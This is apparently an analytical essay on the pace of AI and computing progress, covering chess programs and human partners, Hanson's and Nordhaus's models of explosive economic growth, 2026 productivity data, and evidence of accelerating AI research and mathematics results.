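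Thompson and colleagues describe exponential growth in computing as producing only linear growth in chess performance. That description depends partly on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by four. Measured by that ratio, chess strength also grew exponentially, but more slowly than computing power.

Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. This probably understates the contribution of software, because computing power and algorithms improved over the same decades and a simple correlation cannot separate their effects. They cite a study which found that a modern program on an ordinary 100-megahertz computer from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion.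 To show that the effect of computing power is real, they rely on engineering tests in which the same program does better with more computing. Those tests show that computing power helps, but not how much of the progress it accounts for.

Whatever the division, the trend is steady. AI Impacts also found no jump in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018. Yet in those years chess programs went from losing to the best human players to beating them almost every time. The Elo formula shows how a steady rise in rating could produce this change. The table gives the expected score, against a champion of constant strength, of a program whose rating rises 37.6 points a year.

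| Years from equality with the champion | Rating difference | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 before | −752 | 1% |
| 10 before | −376 | 10% |
| 5 before | −188 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 after | +188 | 75% |
| 10 after | +376 | 90% |
| 20 after | +752 | 99% |

The rate of improvement is the same in every row, but a champion who looked only at results would see little change for many years and then lose a large lead within about two decades.

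Chess programs passed champion level around 1997. Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second on 480 specialised processors, won a game against Kasparov in 1996 but lost the match. It won the rematch in May 1997. In 2021 the program Stockfish had a rating of 3,547, while the highest rating any person had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. Taken literally, that gap means Carlsen at his best would score about 2% of the points against Stockfish. The programs are clearly stronger, but the exact figure is doubtful because Thompson and colleagues used games against people only up to 2006 and games between programs after that, and ratings from separate groups of players can drift apart.

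### A person with a program

After Deep Blue's victory, human players could still improve a program's play for a time. In June 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they tied 3–3. The programs seem to have cancelled much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation, though six games between two players are weak evidence.

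Stronger evidence came from a 2005 online "freestyle" tournament, where people could enter with any combination of teammates and computers. The entrants included Hydra, a specialised chess machine, and grandmasters using chess programs. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers, won. Kasparov later credited their skill at directing the computers to analyse the right positions deeply, and concluded that a good working process had mattered more than chess talent or computing power.

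At that time, a person could therefore still improve the play of a program that was much better at chess. Eight years had passed since Deep Blue beat the world champion, and at the average rate programs would have gained about 300 rating points. The amateurs contributed by deciding which lines to examine and which program to believe. Those tasks are close to the ones Licklider had reserved for people, and the result also fits Engelbart's view that methods and training matter as much as equipment.

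A person's contribution can disappear as the program improves, even if the person plays no worse. Suppose a program finds the right move in 90 of 100 difficult positions. Its human partner corrects five of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules it twice, so together they find 93. Later the program finds 98 on its own. The partner still corrects half of its mistakes and wrongly overrules it twice, so together they find only 97.

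| | Program alone | Mistakes corrected | Good moves spoiled | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier program | 90 | 5 | 2 | 93 |
| Later program | 98 | 1 | 2 | 97 |

The partner is as good at chess as before and no more careless, but now harms the team instead of helping it. If the partner never overruled the program, the team would score 98, but the partner would have nothing to do. The partner stops helping when the program is down to four mistakes, because correcting two of them only makes up for spoiling two good moves. The program's own rating does not show when it has reached that point.

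Correspondence chess is the best surviving test of whether people add anything to chess programs, because players have days to think about each move and the international federation allows programs. Nearly every game in the strongest tournaments now ends in a draw, so human judgement gives players little or no measurable advantage over opponents with similar programs and enough computing time.

The draws also make the test less sensitive. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, a player who copies the program's moves will get the same result as one who improves on them slightly, so a person might add something that doesn't change the score. A person might also add more in correspondence chess than in a fast game, where nobody has time to check the program's analysis.

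The records suggest that people still added strength in 2005, but that by the 2020s their contribution at the highest level was at best very hard to detect. The partnership after Deep Blue therefore lasted at least eight years and perhaps two decades. Programs kept improving at roughly the same pace throughout, so the machine's role in chess changed without a break in its rate of progress.

### How far chess generalises

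The link between computing power and performance extends beyond chess. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 246 Elo points in the board game Go. In weather forecasting, the same increase went with three-day temperature forecasts that were off by a third of a degree Fahrenheit less. Computing power for forecasting grew by 48% a year, and the average three-day error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. They found a similar pattern in predicting the shapes of proteins, though they had computing figures for only five systems.

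These figures cannot show what happened to the people. More computing improved both weather forecasts and chess moves, but forecasters could not have done the arithmetic by hand even for the first numerical models, which by one estimate would have needed 204,800 people. A meteorologist may still add something by interpreting the result or warning the public. Finding out requires comparing the machine's work with and without that person.

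In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

When people outperformed the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. The combinations also did relatively better at creating content than at making decisions, although far fewer experiments tested content creation.

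Comparing only people with AI and people without it would not have shown this. The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, which looks like successful extension. Finding out whether the person is still contributing requires a third group, in which the AI works alone.

Unlike the average participant in the experiments, the freestyle players of 2005 improved on programs that were already stronger than they were. Practice may explain much of the difference. Cramton and Stephen had learned how their programs behaved and had several to compare, while people in a short experiment often meet an unfamiliar system and have to guess when to trust it. The poor average results therefore show that people often used their own judgment badly, but don't prove that they had nothing to add.

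The experiments are also dated, because AI systems have changed a great deal since mid-2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, from July 2026, still identifies automatic acceptance of AI's answers as the main failure. A team that accepts every answer does as well as the AI, not worse, but it loses out where the person would have known better. The opposite mistake, wrongly overruling a better system, also does harm, so telling users to be more sceptical, or less, will help only some of them.

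Chess differs from most work in having a fixed goal, and the board contains everything a player needs to know. A manager who asks AI for a business plan may not know what would count as a good one until several drafts exist, and may have information that isn't in any document. Licklider expected that people would still set goals and judge results, at least in the early years, and people have also guided some of the recent proofs by AI.

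Even in chess, whether a computer can replace a person depends on the task. A person adds nothing to a search for the strongest move, but programs cannot replace the players in a contest between people. Human tournaments continue, and a player who secretly consults a program is cheating because the program is stronger.

The speed of improvement affects how long a partnership between people and programs can last. A chess program that gains 37.6 rating points a year takes about 20 years to go from an expected score of 10% against a champion to 90%. Go programs gained an average of 84 points a year, and at that rate the same change takes about nine years. If people can help a program only while its strength is within some range of their own, faster progress leaves them less time to learn how.

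## Economic growth: past accelerations and the effect of computers

Chess programs improved steadily until they no longer needed human partners. If machines could do most kinds of work without people, the economy might grow much faster. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this could happen abruptly, because growth in world output has sped up abruptly before. Calculation has become trillions of times cheaper since 1850, but so far the effect on economic growth is hard to see.

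### Hunting, farming and industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output, from two million BCE to the end of the twentieth century. In the version he preferred, three curves were enough. Each represents a growth mode, a period in which output doubles at a roughly constant interval.

| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Length | Doublings of output |
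|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BCE | 909 years | 6,900 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 CE | 6.3 years | Still under way | Still under way |

The date for industry looks far too late, but it follows from how Hanson combines an old mode with a new one. If x is what the old mode would produce alone and y is what the new one would, then

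output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The higher the value of a, the sharper the switch between growth modes. Hanson estimated 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms. On this account, the industrial transition has been going on for centuries, and the new mode overtook the old one only in 2020.

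### The speed of a fourth mode

Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up 246-fold with farming and another 144-fold with industry. Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large, which would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years (329 weeks) to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower of these rates, the economy would grow several million-fold in a year.

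Hanson estimates the start date of the next growth mode in a similar way. If industry lasts for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If he counts only the doublings of a mode's own contribution while it dominates, the dates are 2067 and 2075. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within a century.

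### Machines that do the work of people

Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or some key technology becomes cheap enough. One such technology might be computers that substitute for most human labour.

A company can double its machines in a few years, but without more workers, each extra machine adds less output than the last. Machines that could do the workers' jobs, including building more machines, would remove this limit. If each machine produced enough in a year, after upkeep, to buy half of another, the number of machines would grow by 50% a year and double every 1.7 years. A human workforce growing by 1% a year takes 70 years to double. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes this as a feedback loop in which more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital.

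The loop requires computers to replace workers, and extending what workers can do is not enough. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gives the example of an aircraft's crew. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit on output per pilot. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and economics, predicted in 1965 that computers would become able to do anything a person can do, but that productivity would not rise much faster than before. Nordhaus thinks that if the first prediction is correct, the second is probably wrong.

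The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such models depend on a parameter having an exact value. If output is proportional to capital raised to the power α, growth continues forever when α is 1 but gradually fades when α is even slightly lower. The objection is correct about the very long run, but the fading can take a long time. Capital must grow about a million-fold before its growth rate halves if α is 0.95, and 32-fold if α is 0.8. It therefore matters how much of production depends on things that machines cannot make more of, such as land.

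This mechanism supports faster growth but not a doubling time of two weeks. Hanson noted that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years. Hutter (2012) calculates in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that an economy tied to the speed of computing would double about every 18 months, only ten times as fast as one that doubles every 15 years. The two-week figure comes entirely from extrapolating the earlier transitions.

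### How much the early record can show

Two transitions are very few to generalise from. Hanson adds a third by treating the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as the growth mode before hunting. The transition to hunting then sped up growth about 150 times, close to the speed-ups in the other two transitions, but he admits that brain size does not translate directly into economic output.

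The data for the hunting mode are also very sparse. Hanson's only population estimates before 10,000 BCE are about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. The geneticists who supplied the first estimate said only that they could not reject exponential growth. No one measured output directly, so for most of history Hanson calculates it from population by assuming that people lived close to subsistence.

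The forecast also depends on the choice of model. Hanson tried a simple sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error was 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for his preferred version, but the speed-ups in this model imply that the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years.

Hanson tested his models using only figures up to 1900. His preferred version gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but it put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it grew 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth.

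Hanson's preferred curves imply that the world economy would grow by about 5% a year in 2000 and almost 6% by 2026, but in recent years it has grown by about 3%. His forecast that the economy will come to double in weeks starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, a pace that the world economy has never reached and is not approaching.

### A smooth curve through the same record

A hyperbola describes the same history without separate modes. Open Philanthropy traces this approach from von Foerster's population curve to the economist Michael Kremer, who added an explanation in 1993. In his account, more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people, so growth speeds up as the economy expands.

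The best hyperbola Hanson fitted to his data reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, far worse than his modes. However, the comparison gives the modes an advantage, because his preferred model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

The two descriptions differ most clearly about the farming era. Under Hanson's model, the growth rate stayed steady for thousands of years. Under the simplest hyperbola, where the growth rate doubles whenever output does, it would have risen almost 200-fold as output doubled 7.6 times. Good data could easily distinguish the two, but ancient population estimates are rough, and Hanson found swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years that neither curve explains. *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster over the last two centuries than before, but leaves open whether this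 came from continuous acceleration or a new mode. The acceleration during the Industrial Revolution is therefore well documented, but there is only weak evidence for the size of the earlier one.

Hyperbolic curves have also fit the data from recent decades poorly. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, fits accelerating curves to population and economic output, with a critical point around 2050. It treats the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as a sign that a new regime is approaching. This makes the claim of acceleration hard to test, because a slowdown would normally count as evidence against it.

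A simpler explanation is that people stopped having more children as they became richer, which broke Kremer's loop. One contributor to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, thinks population growth may have driven the historical acceleration but won't do so in future. Machines that could do people's work, including research, might restore the loop. The hyperbola and Hanson's modes are therefore both consistent with another acceleration, but neither can be used to predict when it would happen.

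### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Liang (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (roughly, "Who wants to try mass unemployment?"), writes that this puzzled economists for almost ten years, until the computer's contribution appeared in the mid-1990s.

The revival in productivity growth was short. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In Nordhaus's 2015 draft, it rose in the United States until the mid-2000s and then fell, and its average for 1990 to 2012 was slightly below that of earlier decades. In his longer series, it peaks in the 1950s and is only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. The cost of calculation fell fastest between 1985 and 2006, so a very large acceleration in computing brought at most a decade or so of better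 growth.

Computers were a small part of the economy. They and their accessories made up 0.7% of the value of private assets in the United States in 1990 and 0.5% in 2012. Companies had far more computing power in 2012, but it had become so cheap that its share of their assets fell.

### When other inputs stay scarce

Nordhaus points out that people can't eat the output of a phone. Producing most things still takes labour, energy and materials, so the effect of cheap calculation depends on how easily it can replace them.

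Suppose an economy spends 5% of its resources on calculation and 95% on everything else. Over 60 years calculation becomes a trillion times cheaper, and nothing else improves. If every product needs a fixed amount of calculation, the same goods can then be made with about 95% of the resources. The economy can therefore produce 5.3% more, which adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Another trillionfold fall in the cost of calculation would add practically nothing.

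Economists measure the ease of replacing one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If calculation becomes 1% cheaper relative to other inputs, producers use about σ% more of it relative to them. With p as the new price of calculation compared with the old one, the cost of a unit of output falls from 1 to

cost = (0.05 p^(1−σ) + 0.95)^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes p^0.05.

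| σ | Output after 60 years | Growth per year | Final share of spending on calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 times | 0.09% | Almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.11 times | 0.17% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 4 times | 2.3% | 5% |
| 1.25 | 6.7 million times | 30% | 98% |

A fall in the cost of computing can leave growth almost unchanged or transform it, depending on the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce inputs limit growth. If it is above 1, producers keep switching to computing until it makes up nearly the whole economy. The share of spending that goes to computing shows which case applies, and the falling share of computers in private assets suggests that scarce inputs still limit growth.

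Data on consumer spending support the same conclusion. Nordhaus examined up to 89 categories of American spending since 1929 and found that those with the fastest-falling prices tended to shrink slightly as a share of the total. This shift slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied similar reasoning to AI in 2024. Liang explains that Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. For example, if AI affected 5% of all work and saved 13% of its cost, the gain would be about 0.65%. Acemoglu estimated a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. But AI systems can now carry out much longer tasks, so the share he assumed is probably too low. The method also leaves out any later reorganisation of production around the cheaper input, which produces nearly all the growth in the table's last row.

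### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus built a model in which information capital, meaning computers, software and similar assets, improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth stays moderate for decades, then accelerates sharply after about 70 years. Wages eventually rise steeply too, even though workers receive a shrinking share of income. Nordhaus calls the point when growth passes 20% a year an economic singularity, and he worked out which statistics would change as an economy approached it.

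The final version, Nordhaus (2021), uses six tests. The table gives the results from the 2017 revision, which used the same six.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding for the United States | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Unclear |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Well below its peak in the 1950s | No |
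| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Slowly falling since 1960 | No |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Slowly rising | Yes |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss improvements in computers | No broad rise | No |

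Only two of Nordhaus's six tests were met, both weakly. In his model, economic growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At its recent pace, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, though he called this tentative and recommended repeating the tests.

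His straight-line extrapolations are the weakest part, because growth in his own model does not follow a straight line. The tests also look for a gradual shift in spending, so they might miss a new technology that suddenly became able to replace workers.

Nordhaus considered whether official statistics were leaving out benefits of computers, but his 2015 draft appears to contain two arithmetic errors. It puts consumers' purchases of information technology at 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians underestimated the improvement in these goods by 10 percentage points a year, measured growth would be 0.25 points too low, not the 0.025 he gives. His assumptions about free internet services imply a benefit of about $400 billion a year by 2015, three times his figure, which would add another 0.1 points to annual growth. Together these adjustments would add noticeably to productivity growth of 1.0%, but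 they would not suggest an approaching singularity, especially as official figures also left out much of the benefit of earlier inventions such as antibiotics.

### The evidence in 2026

In the United States, output per hour outside farming grew by 2.3% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This returned growth to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2%. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter alone, but quarterly figures are unreliable. The preliminary estimate for that quarter was 3.6%, and growth over the full year was 2.4%.

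The economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees the effect of AI in recent productivity figures. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. He argues that the economy is leaving an investment phase, in which companies pay for a new technology before they benefit from it. He points out that output kept growing in 2025 although revised figures showed only 181,000 new jobs, down from an initial 584,000. This is good evidence that productivity rose, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

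*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has older causes. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all. The economists completed most of their analysis in June, so a strong effect in the second half of the year could still change their conclusion.

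Investment has changed much more. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice that in 2026. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* puts their projected investment for 2027 at $1.09 trillion, about 19% of US private fixed investment. Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the spending implies they expect a productivity boom. Companies can be wrong about this, as many were when they bought their first computers in the 1950s.

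These figures strengthen the evidence on the two tests that Nordhaus already counted as positive. Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.3% went to capital and other income. If that share rose by half a percentage point a year, it would reach 80% in the early 2090s, close to Nordhaus's projection. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reported in September that workers' share had reached a record low before any AI boom, so the decline is not itself a sign of AI. Spending on data centres is probably making information capital grow faster than before, although AI chips lose value quickly. Productivity growth has risen back to its postwar average, but this does not meet Nordhaus's test.

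The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the six indicators and cautions that even positive readings would not prove that explosive growth is coming.

Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030, and an extreme one in which growth reaches 15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but expect long delays before this affects output. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable expectation.

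Economists could soon use Nordhaus's tests to distinguish some of these scenarios. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, several times as fast as the recent trend. Economists would notice that within a year or two. A transition like the one Hanson describes would come with much less warning. In his example, the new growth mode raises a growth rate of, say, 4% to only 4.24% in the first year that anyone could notice it, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

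## AI progress in 2025 and 2026: tests for a change of pace

Economic statistics are slow to show whether AI has begun to improve faster, because companies may take years to change how they work. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested AI systems directly by measuring how well they plan machine-learning experiments. They found that this ability had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before.

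### Getting more from each experiment

TasteVal is a set of eight research tasks of the kind AI companies face, such as choosing the text to train a language model on. The AI system under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results. The same second system always writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours, so a model that plans badly can't compensate by programming well. Twenty-four human researchers worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

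The score, called a compute multiplier, compares how much chip time the human and a model need to reach the same result. If the human needed 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never matches the human's result, the score is based on when the human reached the model's result. A model that uses all 40 hours to reach a result the human had after four gets a multiplier of 0.1. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 0.03. The best model tested, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scores 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

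This comparison stops working far from human level, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then linked the scales using models that could be measured against two references. Nordhaus linked clerks to modern computers in much the same way, with the same risk of error. The ratio between two references varied up to ninefold across tasks.

### The break in December 2025

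On a logarithmic chart, a single straight line fits the multipliers poorly, with the oldest and newest models above it and those in the middle below. Jaffe and Sherburn applied the Chow test, which Nordhaus had used to date his break to 1944, at every release date with at least three models on each side. The fit improved most with a break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

Anyone who tries enough dates will find an apparent break, even in a steady trend with random scatter. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore repeated their search on 3,000 artificial series that had the same scatter but no break. Fewer than one in a thousand produced a break as strong as the one in the real data.

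The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0). Opus 5.5 has about eight times the multiplier of GPT-5.2. That gain took roughly nine months and would have taken three and a half years at the old pace. The exact date of the break is less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their data, 48% of the samples put the break at GPT-5.2 and most of the others put it at a nearby release. The evidence for a break weakened most when they left out the two newest models, though 82% of the samples still showed one.

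Only six of the 17 models in the fit came out before GPT-5.2, which is why the earlier doubling time is imprecise. The test also compared the break with only one alternative, a constant growth rate. The result is good evidence against steady exponential growth, but a smooth acceleration might fit as well as a break, as it did in the records Nagy and colleagues studied.

### Large savings and modest improvements

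Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the quality of each model's final result, regardless of how much computing it had used. Quality doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break (p = 0.12).

The quality score and the compute multiplier can rise by very different amounts because the last improvements take the most time. Suppose the human researcher reaches 90% of their final score in 10 hours and needs 30 more for the rest. A model that finishes at 90% has a multiplier of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, and one that finishes at 100% has a multiplier of 1. An 11% better result then counts as a fourfold gain in efficiency. The real scores show a similar pattern, with the quality score rising 24% from GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5.5 and the compute multiplier rising almost fourfold.

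If this explains part of the break, the two measures should move closer together when everyone has less time, because fewer runs reach the flat stretch. With shorter budgets they did move closer, as the compute multiplier doubled more slowly and quality doubled faster. A laboratory that is short of chips still gains a great deal from needing half as many hours, but the models' results did not suddenly become much better in December 2025.

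The tasks are also tidier than most research, with a clear score that takes minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by half or slightly more. The growth between models changed less. Opus 5.0 had eight times the multiplier of Opus 4.5 with the scoring visible and about nine times with it hidden.

TasteVal does not test the choice of which problem to study, and it provides little evidence about originality. A check of 540 of the models' submissions against published research found no structurally new component, but it found none in the human submissions either.

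### Two accelerations in 2024

Broader measures point to earlier dates for a change of pace. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests the index for a change of slope, using data up to December 2025, and reports a similar test on METR's task-length series.

| Measure | Break | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
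| Efficiency of experiments (compute multiplier) | December 2025 | Doubled every 14.0 months | Doubled every 3.0 months |
| Quality of experimental results | None found | Doubled every 14.6 months | No clear change |
| Capabilities index | April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year |
| Length of tasks | October 2024 | | 40% faster |

The evidence for a break in the index is moderate. The fit uses only 17 record-setting models, and the data favour two lines over one by a factor of about six. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve. The index's scale is also arbitrary, and stretching it differently could make the break larger or remove it.

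Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps. The dates fit loosely at best. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but the 90% interval for the break in the index ends in August. METR's October date fits better, but the recent readings in that series are very uncertain. Task length rose from 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a doubling every four months. The confidence interval for the 289-minute figure runs from 109 minutes to 1,225. At the lower end, the doubling time would be seven months, the same as METR's long-run average, which would mean no acceleration.

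The break in TasteVal doesn't contradict the two breaks in 2024. Epoch AI's tests could not have found the TasteVal break, because their data stop just as that change begins. TasteVal's fit includes only two models from before October 2024, too few for its search to have considered either of the 2024 breaks.

More recent figures suggest that the index is still rising at the faster pace, or above it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The leading model a year earlier scored 154, so the gain was about 20 points instead of 15. This is a single data point, and the scale shifts slightly whenever Epoch AI recalculates it.

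General progress does not explain the break in TasteVal. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points afterwards. If models' ability to plan experiments had improved only in step with their other abilities, the number of points per doubling would have stayed the same.

### Better algorithms

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms, rather than more computing, have contributed most of the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high.

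Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. If both figures are right, a dollar spent on training achieves about nine times as much after a year, and most of the gain comes from algorithms. A count of operations per second, such as Hilbert and López's, would not include the gain from algorithms, so hardware growth could look steady even if AI progress broke from its earlier pace.

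Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, following a similar release by OpenAI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code by rewarding success. Epoch AI associates the acceleration of 2024 with this second stage, so there could be a break in what the finished models can do even if the loss curve were perfectly smooth.

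### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest sudden change is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

An older study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, followed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half are resolved within 100 years. At that baseline rate, about 21 of 100 open problems would be resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which agrees with djbinder's finding of fewer than 32. Resolving 32 would take 56 years, so the half-year was a jump of about 55 years on AI Impacts' scale.

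Ranking by mentions has some obvious weaknesses:

- It measures attention, which is not the same as importance or difficulty.
- If mentions add up over many years, the ranking favours problems that stayed open for a long time, and earlier decades will look emptier than they were.
- Related problems can fall together. An algorithm that disproves one well-known hypothesis about the difficulty of computing may also disprove a stronger version that has its own place on the list.
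- Famous problems are targets. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls a list of open problems a bullseye painted on a field.

Bookkeeping can also distort such counts. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some changed only because somebody had found or checked an old solution.

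The year still looks extraordinary under a different ranking. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more, considering each problem's reach and fame. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, fully solving 63% of them and settling special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 90 of the 372 are on the ProofAtlas list.

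AI also did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which can require more searching than argument. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The number of failures also matters, because a count of successes alone would hide differences in the success rate. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced results on 9% of them and full solutions to about 6%. In an earlier announcement the success rate was 45%. The difference presumably reflects which problems the company chose.

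It is too early to say whether this is a jump or a trend break, since the count covers only one half-year at the new pace. A fixed list will also soon become a poor measure of progress, because once the easier problems are solved, fewer will be solved in each period even if AI keeps improving.

### Who found the proofs?

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's October papers included a proof that none of them has a real part above 7/8, the first result to exclude zeros from a whole strip. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

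Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). So for much of the work, Claude seems to have extended what a skilled mathematician could do. Only a run without Alpöge could show whether his guidance was necessary or just saved time.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a case with less human involvement, in which an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The 3-SAT problem gives a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables and asks whether any combination of values satisfies them all. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and computer scientists had widely assumed that the number of steps must grow exponentially with n whatever the method. In the new algorithm the exponent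 grows more slowly than n, so for large problems each extra variable multiplies the number of steps, on average, by a factor close to 1.

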